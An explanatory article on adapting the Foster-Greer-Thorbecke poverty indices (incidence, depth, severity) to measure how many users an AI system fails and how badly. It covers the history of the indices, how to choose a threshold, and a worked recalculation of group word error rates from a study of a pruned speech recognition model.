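# Measuring how many users an AI system fails, how far and how severely: Foster-Greer-Thorbecke indices for evaluation across groups

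## What the three indices measure and where they come from

The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke (FGT) indices are statistics that economists use to measure poverty. *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 1984) introduced them, and the World Bank, United Nations agencies and many governments now report them regularly. The three most widely used are the share of people whose income falls below a poverty line, the average amount by which incomes fall short of that line, and a similar average that gives more weight to larger shortfalls. The same calculations work with any score for each person, not just income, and a lowest acceptable score, so an evaluator can apply them to the users of an AI system.

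Developers usually report the quality of an AI system as an average over a test set, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. An average doesn't show who gets the wrong answers. Suppose 95 percent of a system's users get correct answers 92 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent, who speak a less common dialect, get them half the time. Overall accuracy is about 90 percent, the same as for a system that gives every user correct answers 90 percent of the time.

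The usual remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's performance separately for each slice of the test data, where a slice is a subset chosen by user group, task or both. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) argues that aggregate figures can obscure poor performance for people who are badly represented in the test data, and that separate figures have proved very good at exposing it. Researchers have evaluated face recognition this way since the early 2000s, splitting results by pose, lighting, race, gender and age. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported error rates for commercial face recognition systems by race, sex, age and country of birth.

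A table of results for eight groups of users and five tasks has forty slices, and a new version of the system will probably do better on some and worse on others. Suppose it gains on 27 and loses on 13. Without a rule for combining the results, two honest readers can point to different rows and disagree about whether the system has become better or worse for the people the old version served badly. Averaging the rows brings back the original problem. An FGT index combines them in a way that gives weight only to the failures.

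### The formula

A unit is whatever the evaluator counts as falling short or not: a user, a conversation, or a group represented by its average. Each unit has a score *y*, higher being better. The line *z* is the lowest acceptable score. A unit below the line counts as failed, and a unit exactly on it does not. For a failed unit, the gap is the shortfall as a share of the line:

$$g = \frac{z - y}{z}$$

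Every other unit has a gap of zero. With the line at 0.80, a score of 0.60 gives a gap of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. For *n* units the index is then

$$P_\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y_i < z} g_i^{\alpha}$$

The sum includes only the units below the line, but *n* is the total number of units. The weight parameter α can be zero or any positive number, and it sets how much the size of a gap matters.

When α is 0, every gap in the sum becomes 1, because any positive number to the power zero is 1. The sum is then the number of failed units, and P₀ is the share of all units that fall below the line. This is incidence, also called the headcount ratio. When α is 1, the gaps are unchanged, and P₁, or depth, is the average gap over all units, zeros included. When α is 2, each gap is squared, and so weighted by its own size, which gives P₂, or severity. A unit whose gap is twice as large as another's adds twice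 as much to depth and four times as much to severity. α can also be higher, and as it grows the index comes to depend on the worst-off unit alone.

If scores cannot go below zero, gaps lie between 0 and 1, and raising them to a higher power makes them smaller. Severity therefore never exceeds depth, and depth never exceeds incidence. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* warns that the index may be vanishingly small when α is very large. An incidence of 0.40 means the system fails two users in five, but a severity of 0.04 means very little until it is compared with the severity for another model or year.

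### Two models with the same average

Take five users and a line at 0.80.

| | Scores of the five users | Mean | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Model B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.76, 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.041 |

Both models fail two users out of five. Under model A, each of the two has a gap of 0.25. Under model B, one has a gap of only 0.05 and the other a gap of 0.45. The gaps add up to 0.50 for each model, so depth is 0.50/5 = 0.10 for both. The squared gaps add up to 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 for model A and 0.0025 + 0.2025 = 0.205 for model B. Dividing these sums by five gives the last column.

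Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, a retrospective that came out in 2010, give a formula that shows where the difference comes from:

$$P_2 = H\left[I^2 + (1-I)^2 C^2\right]$$

Here *H* is incidence, *I* is the average gap among the failed units, and *C*² is the variance of the failed units' scores divided by the square of their mean. Both models have *H* = 0.40 and *I* = 0.25. Model A's two failed users have equal scores, so *C*² is zero and severity is 0.40 × 0.0625 = 0.025. For model B, *C*² is about 0.071, and the second term adds 0.016 to severity because its two failed users have unequal scores.

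Reporting *I* by itself is a bad idea because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose model B improves so that the user at 0.76 reaches 0.80 and nobody else's score changes. The average gap among the failed users jumps from 0.25 to 0.45, because only the user with the very low score is left. Depth, which divides by all five users, falls from 0.10 to 0.09, as it should.

Some versions of the formula don't divide the shortfall by the line. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), for example, includes an FGT definition that uses the plain shortfall, *z* − *y*. With a single fixed line, this multiplies every value by *z* to the power α and changes no ranking, but values from the two versions are not interchangeable. Without the division, the severities in the table would become 0.016 and 0.026.

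### From Sen's demand to the 1984 paper

In the early 1970s, economists discussing how to measure poverty mostly argued about where to draw the poverty line. Amartya Sen's *Poverty* (1976) addressed the next step, how to summarize the poverty of the people below the line in one number. Sen objected that existing measures ignored how income was distributed among the poor. His index accounted for this by weighting each poor person's shortfall by that person's rank among the poor.

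One objection to the weights in Sen's index was that they depended on a person's rank, meaning how many other poor people were better off, and not on how far that person was from the poverty line. The index also caused a practical problem for the economist Sudhir Anand, who applied it to Malaysia in 1977 but could not split the total by region and had to go back to the headcount.

Meanwhile Erik Thorbecke, a development economist at Cornell University, was advising the Kenyan government on a development plan centered on reducing malnutrition. A 1975 survey of rural households covered about 70 percent of the population, and nobody had yet analyzed it systematically. It was detailed enough to show how many calories each household fell short by, so a bare count of the hungry would have discarded most of the information. When Sen visited Cornell in October 1979, Thorbecke told him he had doubts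 about the rank weights and mentioned an alternative. Thorbecke's student Joel Greer then wrote a thesis proposal based on a measure that weighted each shortfall by its own size, which is P₂. James Foster, a theorist in the same department who was working on inequality measures that can be broken down by group, joined them.

Foster, Greer and Thorbecke had a draft by July 1980. The editor of *Econometrica* said "I am not anxious to publish 'another poverty index'" and put the chance of acceptance at about one half. The journal published the paper in 1984, with a short illustration using household data from Nairobi. The FGT index resolved Anand's difficulty because its overall value is the average of the group indices, weighted by group size. Martin Ravallion later called the three indices "incidence, depth and severity" in *Poverty comparisons*. According to Foster and colleagues, these names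 caught on at the World Bank and among policymakers.

### Three requirements, and which index meets them

Economists judge a poverty measure by listing properties that it ought to have and checking whether it has them. Three matter most here.

Under the focus property, an index should not change when a unit above the line gains or loses but stays above it. Incidence, depth and severity all have this property.

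Monotonicity means that the index should rise when a failed unit's score falls. Depth and severity meet this requirement, but incidence does not because, as the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) notes, the headcount stays the same as people below the line become poorer.

The transfer condition requires an index to rise when a failed unit loses some of its score and a better-off failed unit gains the same amount. Of the three indices, only severity meets it.

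The step from model A to model B is roughly this sort of transfer, except that the two users start with equal scores. One user's score falls by 0.16 and the other's rises by the same amount. Incidence and depth do not change. If the transfer goes a little further, to scores of 0.80 and 0.40, incidence falls from 0.40 to 0.20 because one of the two users has now reached the line. Depth remains at 0.10, and severity rises to 0.050. A developer who tracked only the share of failed users would record a success, even though the change lowered the score of the user who was already worst off.

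Whether an evaluator should want the transfer property depends on what a low score does to the person who gets it. The case is fairly easy to make for incomes, since losing a dollar hurts more the less one has. But suppose the score is the share of words a captioning system gets right for a deaf viewer. Captions with 60 percent of the words right may be as useless as captions with 44 percent right. If so, model A leaves two people without usable captions, while model B leaves only one and gives the other captions that nearly pass. Model B is then better, but the severity index favors model A. Severity is the right index when each further point lost does more harm than the one before.

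The three indices measure only failure, so the average still has to be reported next to them. If the scores of model A's three well-served users all dropped from 0.90 to 0.80, the mean would fall to 0.72, but none of the indices would change.

All three indices are also shares or averages, which can improve for bad reasons. Foster and colleagues give the case of Sub-Saharan Africa, where the proportion of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4 percent in 1981 to 50.9 percent in 2005 while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. They also discuss the economist Ravi Kanbur's point that measured poverty falls when poor people die sooner than others. Similarly, users who give up on an AI product drop out of its data. If one of model A's two failed users stops using the system, incidence falls from 0.40 to 0.25 but nobody is better served. Kanbur and a coauthor proposed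 keeping people who die early in the data, at the low income they would have been expected to have, until they would have reached a normal lifespan. Evaluators could do something similar for users who quit, but they would have to guess at scores that no one observed.

### Uses outside income

The nearest precedent for scoring an AI system with these indices is Denny (2002), *New methods for comparing literacy across populations*, which applied them to adults' test scores from 12 countries in the International Adult Literacy Survey. Incidence here is the ordinary illiteracy rate, the share of adults who score below a critical level. Depth and severity also account for how far below it they score. Using the indices gave a different pattern of literacy problems from the illiteracy rates alone, both between countries and within some populations.

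Applying the indices to test scores is closer to AI evaluation than applying them to money, because test scores and benchmark scores are both constructed scales. They also share a weakness. Measuring incidence requires only a ranking and a cutoff, but measuring depth and severity also requires that ten points lost near the cutoff be the same size of loss as ten points lost far below it. Numerical scores alone don't guarantee this.

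The World Bank's *Learning Poverty Measure* (2021) has since applied a very similar method to children. It starts from the share of children who cannot read and understand a simple text by age 10, about 53 percent in low- and middle-income countries, and adds gap and severity figures, though without the FGT name. The Bank ties each figure to a different response. If two countries have the same share of failing readers, the one with the larger gap needs more effort on foundational skills. If two countries have the same gap, the one with higher severity needs teaching that can adapt to very unequal pupils. Children who are out of school have no test score, and the Bank counts all of them as below the minimum, which is a blunt way to handle missing data. *Learning Poverty* (Azevedo, 2020) used gap and severity measures to simulate the effect of COVID-19 school closures, and found that they changed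 how the world's regions ranked by learning lost.

The extra indices do not always change how groups rank. Foster and colleagues describe a study of child malnutrition, measured by height for age, in which India ranked worst on incidence, depth and severity. They also describe a study of public housing in Britain that counted rent above 25 percent of a tenant's income as the failure. In that study, switching from a headcount to a modified index with α = 3 reordered the regions. The housing study also reverses the formula to measure the excess over a ceiling, which is useful for AI evaluation because many AI metrics are error rates, where high is bad.

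A limited search in late 2026 found no published work that scores an AI system with the FGT indices. Research that involves both AI and the indices usually uses machine learning to estimate poverty. *Predicting Poverty* (2025), a typical example, compares statistical and machine-learning models that predict poverty rates when survey data are incomplete. No model was best in every case, and one that did well with a low poverty line could do badly with a high one.

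## Choosing the unit, the score and the line

Before using the formula, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one unit, what its score measures, and how low a score counts as failure. Poverty economists get most of this from household surveys, which record people and their incomes. An AI evaluator usually starts with a log of answers, and how they turn those answers into units determines whether depth and severity contain any information.

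### One answer as the unit

Suppose each answer is a unit that scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever the line lies above 0 and up to 1, a wrong answer has a gap of

$$g = \frac{z - 0}{z} = 1$$

and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Incidence, depth and severity therefore all equal the failure rate. If 12 percent of the answers are wrong, each index is 0.12, and two of the three are redundant. The indices add something only when units have graded scores.

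A lot of AI tests mark each answer as simply right or wrong. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), for example, gave language models professional exams in privacy and AI governance and gave no partial credit on any question. If the question were the unit, the indices would all equal the share of wrong answers. If the whole exam is the unit, the score is the percentage of correct answers, and a model that gets 60 percent when the pass mark is 75 percent has a gap of (75 − 60)/75, or 0.20.

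*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) has both binary and graded data. Its multiple-choice questions are marked right or wrong, but a panel grades written cases against set criteria, and experts grade how well a model takes a medical history from a simulated patient. The researchers put each multiple-choice question to each model five times, with the options in a different order each time, and kept the majority answer, so a question that a model gets right three times out of five counts the same as one it always gets right. Keeping the share of correct answers, 0.6 or 1.0 in these cases, would have given each question a graded score.

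Grouping right-or-wrong answers by user has a similar effect. Suppose ten users each ask ten questions, the line is at 0.80, and two systems each get 80 of the 100 answers right, so their failure rate per answer is the same. The first system gets eight answers right for every user, so nobody falls below the line and all three indices are zero. The second gets every answer right for eight users and none right for the other two, so all three indices are 0.20.

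### Users, conversations and group averages

Whether to count users or conversations depends on how the harm happens. A student whose AI tutor is often wrong is harmed gradually, so it makes sense to average over the student's conversations. With medical advice, one bad conversation can cause the harm, and an average can hide it. A user with nine conversations that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.10 has an average of 0.865, which is above a line at 0.80 even if the low-scoring conversation was about a drug dose.

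Counting conversations also gives heavy users more weight. If one person has ninety good conversations and another has ten bad ones, incidence is 0.10 by conversation and 0.50 by person. But a user's average over only a few conversations is partly luck, so some users will fall below the line by chance.

Published results often give nothing finer than an average for each group, so it is tempting to treat each group as a unit. This can make depth and severity too low, and it can never make them too high, provided that each group counts in proportion to its size. The reason is the shape of the function that turns a score into a contribution to the index:

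$$f(y) = \left(\frac{\max(0,\; z - y)}{z}\right)^{\alpha}$$

When α is 1 or more, this function is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For convex functions, Jensen's inequality states that the function of an average is at most the average of the function. For a group *k* with *n*ₖ members and an average score of *ȳ*ₖ, this gives

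$$f(\bar{y}_k) \le \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} f(y_i)$$

Multiplying both sides by the group's share of all units and summing over the groups gives the same inequality for the whole index. Averaging lets some members' high scores cancel others' shortfalls, while the formula counts any score above the line as zero shortfall. The two versions of depth agree only if no group has members on both sides of the line. The two versions of severity agree only if, in every group, either nobody is below the line or all members have the same score.

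Incidence has no such guarantee, because its function jumps at the line and is not convex. It can be wrong in either direction, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe a case where both errors occur. In one group, 95 percent of members are just above the line and 5 percent are far below it. In the other, 95 percent are just below and 5 percent are far above. The scores below, with the line at 0.80, fit their description.

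| | Members' scores | Average | Incidence among members | Depth among members | Depth from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 95% at 0.81, 5% at 0.40 | 0.7895 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Group 2 | 95% at 0.79, 5% at 1.00 | 0.8005 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0 |

Judged by its average, group 1 fails and group 2 passes, although the system fails 95 percent of group 2. If the groups are the same size, overall incidence happens to be one half whether the units are people or groups, but judging by averages identifies group 1 as the failed group when most of the people the system fails are in group 2. Hertweck and colleagues point out that if the line were the amount of food a person needs to survive, this method would rate the group in which 95 percent starve as better off. They are correcting their own earlier work, *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann,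 Hertweck and colleagues, 2023), which required only that each group's expected benefit reach a minimum.

Group averages also depend on which groups someone thought to record. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90 percent defined groups by demographic traits such as sex and race, and only 14 percent by clinical ones such as disease status. They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospital system and identified eleven groups at risk, most of them defined by socioeconomic or clinical traits. A table of averages by race and sex would spread the members of those eleven groups across its rows, where other people's higher scores could hide their shortfalls. A total computed from individual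 scores includes those shortfalls even if nobody has labeled the group.

### What the score should record

A score can record what the system did or what happened to the person afterward. Baumann and colleagues criticize the usual fairness metrics for recording only the decision, as if a favorable decision were equally good for everyone. In their example, a hospital uses a model to choose which cancer patients receive a new drug. Over the next year, a patient cured by the drug without side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, and a treated patient with serious side effects loses 0.8. The patient with side effects counts as a success if the score is whether the patient received the drug, but is the worst off of the three if the score is health.

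The difference can reverse a policy. Patients in the example's minority group are more likely to have side effects, so the model treats fewer of them. Raising their treatment rate to the majority's would mean treating people who can expect to be harmed.

Baumann and colleagues don't use the FGT formula, which needs non-negative scores and a line above zero. Their losses fit the formula if the score is the remaining years of healthy life (1.0, 0.6 or 0.2). A line at 0.6 then means that nobody should end up worse off than without treatment. Untreated patients are exactly on the line, and patients with serious side effects have a gap of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.67.

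### Where a line can come from

Many evaluators compare AI systems with people, and they have to choose which people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI system with the same instructions and tools. Actual baselines can be much smaller. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours and permission to use an AI coding assistant. With only two people, the verdict can depend on whether the stronger or the weaker one sets the line. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and a measure of uncertainty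 for the human result.

A line set at human performance shows whether the system is as good as the human alternative, but a system can meet that line and still not be good enough. Human transcribers may also struggle with an unfamiliar dialect, and a line based on their work would then miss the system's failures on that dialect.

Britain is adding a human line for self-driving vehicles to its regulations. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's consultation on the draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes three possible standards that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had offered: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All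 respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest.

The average driving standard includes people who drive drunk or distracted, so "careful and competent" is a higher standard. A draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on September 9, 2026, and the principles should go before Parliament in 2027.

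The British standard describes behavior, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. To calculate a gap, an evaluator would first have to turn that description into a numerical score, perhaps with the marking scheme that driving examiners use. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, adds that human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions, so an aggregate comparison can hide important differences. For example, a vehicle could drive better than humans overall but worse than them in heavy rain.

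In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe standard setting, the procedure used in educational testing to set a line by expert judgment. Policymakers first decide what the line is for, and teachers write down what a student at the required level can do. A panel of 10 to 15 judges then translates the description into a score. In Angoff's method, each judge imagines students who only just fit the description and estimates their chance of getting each question right. The sum of these chances is the judge's line, and the average of the judges' lines is the provisional line. Policymakers can still move it, for example if they think failing a competent student is worse than passing a weak one.

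Zieky and Perie say that no method of setting the line is purely objective and that there is no "true" line for even a perfect panel to find. They also estimate that panels for twelve school tests would take 312 days of judges' time. But using a panel leaves a record of who chose the line and why, which picking a round number like 80 percent does not.

The US Medical Licensing Examination is a current example. Its management committee raised the pass mark for one part from 214 to 218, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). The committee left the pass mark for another part unchanged after considering surveys, trends in results, the precision of the scores, and recommendations from independent panels of physicians and educators (USMLE, 2024).

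Borrowing a line takes less work than setting one. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* compared its models with the pass mark for human candidates. Panels set such marks for people, who usually have abilities that the exam doesn't test, so the same mark may be too low for software. Evaluators who use a language model to grade answers also often borrow a line, checking the model's agreement with other graders against a scale that calls a value above 0.61 "substantial". That scale comes from behavioral science with human raters, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls its use as a pass mark for AI graders a category error. Professional testing standards, quoted in *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), warn that the validity of conclusions drawn from a test may depend on the cut score.

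A line can also mark the point where harm begins. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a medicine where each patient needs one pill and half a pill does nothing. The line is then one pill, and finding it doesn't require a panel.

They also use an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, everyone dies. If eight people get five and two get nothing, eight survive. Yet the FGT index with squared gaps (α = 2) is lower, meaning less deprivation, when everyone dies (0.04) than when eight survive (0.2).

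| | Survivors | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four units each | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Five units for eight people, none for two | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Both distributions have the same depth, but severity is five times higher for the one that saves eight people. Only incidence ranks them correctly. The case for a particular line is strongest when crossing it determines the outcome, but then the size of a shortfall may not matter at all. Where harm grows gradually, the size matters, but it is much harder to justify a line at 0.80 rather than 0.75.

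### Fixed and relative lines

All the lines so far stay fixed when the system improves. An evaluator could instead define the line by the system's own results, for example as 90 percent of the best-served group's accuracy. Suppose the system is 90 percent accurate for one group and 80 percent accurate for another. The line is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the second group has a gap of 0.01/0.81, or 0.012. If an update raises the first group's accuracy to 95 percent and leaves the second group's unchanged, the line rises to 0.855 and the second group's gap grows to 0.055/0.855, or 0.064. The gap is about five times as large, though the system has not become less accurate for either group.

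The reverse is more worrying, because the developer can make the second group pass by letting the first group's accuracy drop from 90 to 88 percent, which lowers the line to 0.792. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality, because making the better-off worse off can satisfy a rule that demands equal results. A relative line also breaks the focus property, since a change in the score of a group above the line changes the index.

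A relative line makes sense when falling behind others is itself the harm. Some definitions of poverty use one because what people need to take part in a society depends on what others around them have. Likewise, if job applicants all use the same AI system to write their applications, a group that gets weaker help loses when the other group's help improves. In most other cases it is clearer to keep the line fixed and report the difference between groups next to the index.

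Fixed lines still need occasional revision, as the medical exam shows. Human baselines also drift, now that the people in them use AI assistants. When the line changes, the evaluator has to recalculate the results for older versions of the system using the new line, because otherwise a higher standard will make the system seem to have got worse.

### Whether any line marks a real break

In *An Economic Definition of Poverty*, the economist Harold Watts (1969) wrote that poverty "is not really a discrete condition" and that people with incomes 5 percent above the threshold are not much better off than people 5 percent below it. He thought the count of poor people had little to recommend it except simplicity.

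This objection applies most strongly to incidence, because a user who drops from just above the line to just below it adds one full failure to the count but almost nothing to depth or severity.

*How Many Days to Get a Dollar?* (Sterck, 2025) measures poverty without a poverty line. It defines a person's poverty as 1 divided by their income and averages this over everyone, which gives the average time it takes to get one dollar. Someone with half another person's income is twice as poor, at any income level. The World Bank has adopted a version scaled to $25 a day as an indicator of shared prosperity. The $25 only sets the unit, so changing it doesn't affect any rankings.

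The choice of poverty line can determine how much progress there appears to be. Sterck notes that the share of people in poverty fell from 38 percent in 1990 to 8.5 percent in 2024 under the World Bank's line of $2.15 a day, but that progress looks close to zero under some much higher lines. This gives people a reason to pick the line that suits their narrative, and AI developers have the same reason if they choose a line after seeing their results.

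Sterck also surveyed 2,268 members of the public in four countries and 248 academics and policymakers. In one question, respondents judged how much poorer a person on $0.50 a day is than a person on $1.50, given a poverty line of $2.50. About a quarter answered that the two are equally poor, which matches incidence. Fourteen percent of the public and 6 percent of the experts chose "2 times poorer", which matches depth, and very few chose "4 times poorer", which matches severity. About half of each sample chose "3 times poorer", as Sterck's measure implies. The result is evidence against severity as a description of what people mean by poverty. But dividing 1.50 by 0.50 is the easiest calculation in the question, so some of those who chose "3 times poorer" may have been doing arithmetic rather than expressing a view about poverty.

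The reciprocal also works on AI scores. Models A and B, which both have a mean score of 0.78, have average reciprocals of 1.33 and 1.38. Model B is worse on this measure, as it is on severity, and the comparison doesn't require choosing a line. However, a single user with a score of zero makes the average infinite. Hardly anyone has no income at all, but AI systems quite often score zero for some user, especially in a short test.

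Sterck accepts lines in some cases. Water freezes at a definite temperature, aid agencies have to decide who is eligible for a cash transfer, and the police need a speed above which they issue a ticket. The ticket closely parallels the FGT indices, because the fine may also rise with the excess over the limit. Releasing an AI system requires a line too. A transport minister, for example, either authorizes a self-driving vehicle or doesn't, and so needs a minimum standard.

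This reply is right, but it shows only that a release decision needs a minimum for the system as a whole. An evaluator could set that minimum on Sterck's average without asking which users fell short. Setting a line for each user needs a further reason, and there is both a practical one and a moral one. The practical reason is that a developer who wants to warn or compensate the people a system has failed must be able to identify them.

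### Having enough

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters in a distribution is whether everyone has enough. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, note that it requires answers to two questions, "Enough of what?" and "What is enough?" An AI evaluator answers the first by choosing a score and the second by choosing a line. In research on algorithmic fairness, such as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026), "sufficiency" is an unrelated statistical condition on how predictions relate to outcomes in different groups.

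Almost all sufficientarians hold that people below the line have priority, which Basili and colleagues call the positive thesis. Many also accept a negative thesis, that there is no need to redistribute among people at or above the line. The focus property builds the negative thesis into the FGT indices. If the line is 0.80 and a system scores 0.99 for every user in one group and 0.81 for every user in another, all three indices are zero for both groups. Anyone who considers the gap between the groups unfair in itself needs another measure.

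Sufficientarians disagree about what to do when not everyone can have enough. The simplest approach is to count the people who do, which is the same as reporting 1 minus incidence. Basili and colleagues report that critics and some supporters of the view reject this count as a guide to policy. It favors people just short of the line, because they need the least help to cross it. Many supporters want to give more priority to people the farther they are below the line, which is close to the reasoning behind severity. Frankfurt's example shows that this priority can do great harm when falling slightly short is as fatal as getting nothing.

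Hertweck and colleagues would also compare the share of each group that reaches the line, because a high overall count hides an injustice if the 5 percent of people without enough all belong to one group. Requiring equal shares brings back the risk of leveling down, so they also discuss a weaker rule that each group's share must reach some minimum, such as 90 percent. An evaluator who adopts this rule must justify both the score that is enough for a user and the share of each group that must reach it.

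Basili and colleagues find the literature on sufficiency "remarkably elusive" about how to choose the threshold. Some philosophers appeal to an impartial observer, and a few suggest a democratic vote. Basili and colleagues prove that simple majority voting works well if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favorite threshold and likes others less the farther they are from it. Then nobody can get a better result by misstating their preference. If the threshold is a single number, majority voting selects the median of the voters' favorites. A developer could easily copy this by asking an odd number of people, including some who depend on the system, to each write down a threshold before they see any results, and then using the median.

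## Computing the indices and testing the verdict

Engineers often prune a neural network, removing parts such as individual weights or whole layers so that it needs fewer computing resources, and then check that its average error rate has not risen. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) describes a speech recognition system that passed this check even though pruning raised the error rate for the group it already served worst. The paper reports error rates for seven ethnic groups, which are enough to apply the FGT formula. It doesn't use the indices, so every index value below is a new calculation from its figures.

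### A pruned speech model

The system uses the encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, to turn a recording into numerical features. A small network called a projector converts these features into input for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, which writes the transcript. Kolluri and colleagues trained only the projector, on 100 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. They then removed the top two of the encoder's 32 layers, trained a new projector from scratch, and repeated this until eight layers were gone. This gave five versions, including the original, each a complete system that someone could deploy. Training used no information about the speakers' demographic groups.

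The researchers tested every version on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 recorded utterances labeled with the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age, socioeconomic status and first language. They measured word error rate (WER), the number of errors in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. To check whether a difference between two versions might be due to the choice of test utterances, they drew 2,000 random resamples of the utterances and scored both versions on each. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference changed direction.

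Removing two layers lowered the WER over all utterances from 21.6 to 21.1 percent (p = 0.038). The WER rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent for Black speakers (p = 0.009) and fell from 21.5 to 19.0 percent for Native American speakers (p = 0.001). No other group's change was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.13).

Let the score be word accuracy, 1 − WER, and let the line be 0.80, which means a maximum WER of 20 percent. For any group with a higher WER, the gap is (WER − 0.20)/0.80. The paper doesn't report WER for individual utterances, so each utterance gets its group's WER.

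| Group | Utterances | WER, unpruned | Gap | WER, two layers removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3,854 | 13.7% | 0 | 13.1% | 0 |
| Native Hawaiian | 969 | 13.4% | 0 | 13.7% | 0 |
| Hispanic | 2,811 | 20.0% | 0 | 19.2% | 0 |
| White | 5,619 | 20.6% | 0.00750 | 20.1% | 0.00125 |
| Native American | 4,616 | 21.5% | 0.01875 | 19.0% | 0 |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 749 | 23.0% | 0.03750 | 22.3% | 0.02875 |
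| Black | 7,799 | 27.2% | 0.09000 | 28.1% | 0.10125 |

Four groups fail under the unpruned model. Together they have 18,783 utterances, so incidence is 18,783/26,417, or 71.1 percent. Native American speakers pass after pruning, which leaves 14,167 failed utterances and an incidence of 53.6 percent. For depth, multiply each gap by the group's number of utterances, add up the products and divide by the total:

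$$P_1^{\text{unpruned}} = \frac{42.14 + 86.55 + 28.09 + 701.91}{26{,}417} = 0.0325$$

$$P_1^{\text{pruned}} = \frac{7.02 + 21.53 + 789.65}{26{,}417} = 0.0310$$

For severity, square the gaps before multiplying:

$$P_2^{\text{unpruned}} = \frac{0.32 + 1.62 + 1.05 + 63.17}{26{,}417} = 0.00250$$

$$P_2^{\text{pruned}} = \frac{0.01 + 0.62 + 79.95}{26{,}417} = 0.00305$$

Pruning therefore improves the average, incidence and depth, and makes severity about 22 percent worse. The same calculation for all five versions gives:

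| Layers removed | WER, all utterances | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 71.1% | 0.0325 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 53.6% | 0.0310 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 81.7% | 0.0700 | 0.0101 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 100% | 0.1473 | 0.0306 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 100% | 0.2167 | 0.0601 |

Incidence reaches 100 percent once six layers are gone and can't register any further damage. Depth and severity keep rising.

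### Checking the result

The weights are worth rechecking, because averaging the seven group rates by number of utterances gives 21.4 percent before pruning and 21.0 percent after, slightly below the published figures. Weighting by minutes of audio gives closer figures of 21.6 and 21.2 percent, probably because WER is calculated over words and longer recordings contain more of them. With minutes as weights, all three indices move in the same direction as before: incidence falls from 71.7 to 54.8 percent, depth falls from 0.0335 to 0.0322, and severity rises from 0.0026 to 0.0032.

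The significance tests cast more doubt on the fall in depth. Native American speakers' WER improved by 2.5 points, but only 1.5 points count, because their WER was 1.5 points above the ceiling before pruning. Multiplied by 4,616 utterances, that is a gain of 6,924. The loss for Black speakers is 0.9 points times 7,799 utterances, or 7,019. These two significant changes almost cancel out, and alone they would raise depth very slightly, from 0.03251 to 0.03255. The fall to 0.0310 comes entirely from small improvements for white speakers and for Middle Eastern and North African speakers that are not statistically significant. The evidence for the rise in severity is better, because the rise comes almost entirely from the significant loss for Black speakers.

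The p-values also reflect only one source of random variation. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version once, with a single random seed, so their resampling can't show how much the error rates would change if they trained the same version again. A difference of 0.9 points between two versions may be partly due to randomness in training.

Group rates hide the variation between speakers, so depth and severity are probably higher for both models when measured across individual speakers. It is hard to tell from this which model would do better, because pruning could change the spread within a group as well as its average.

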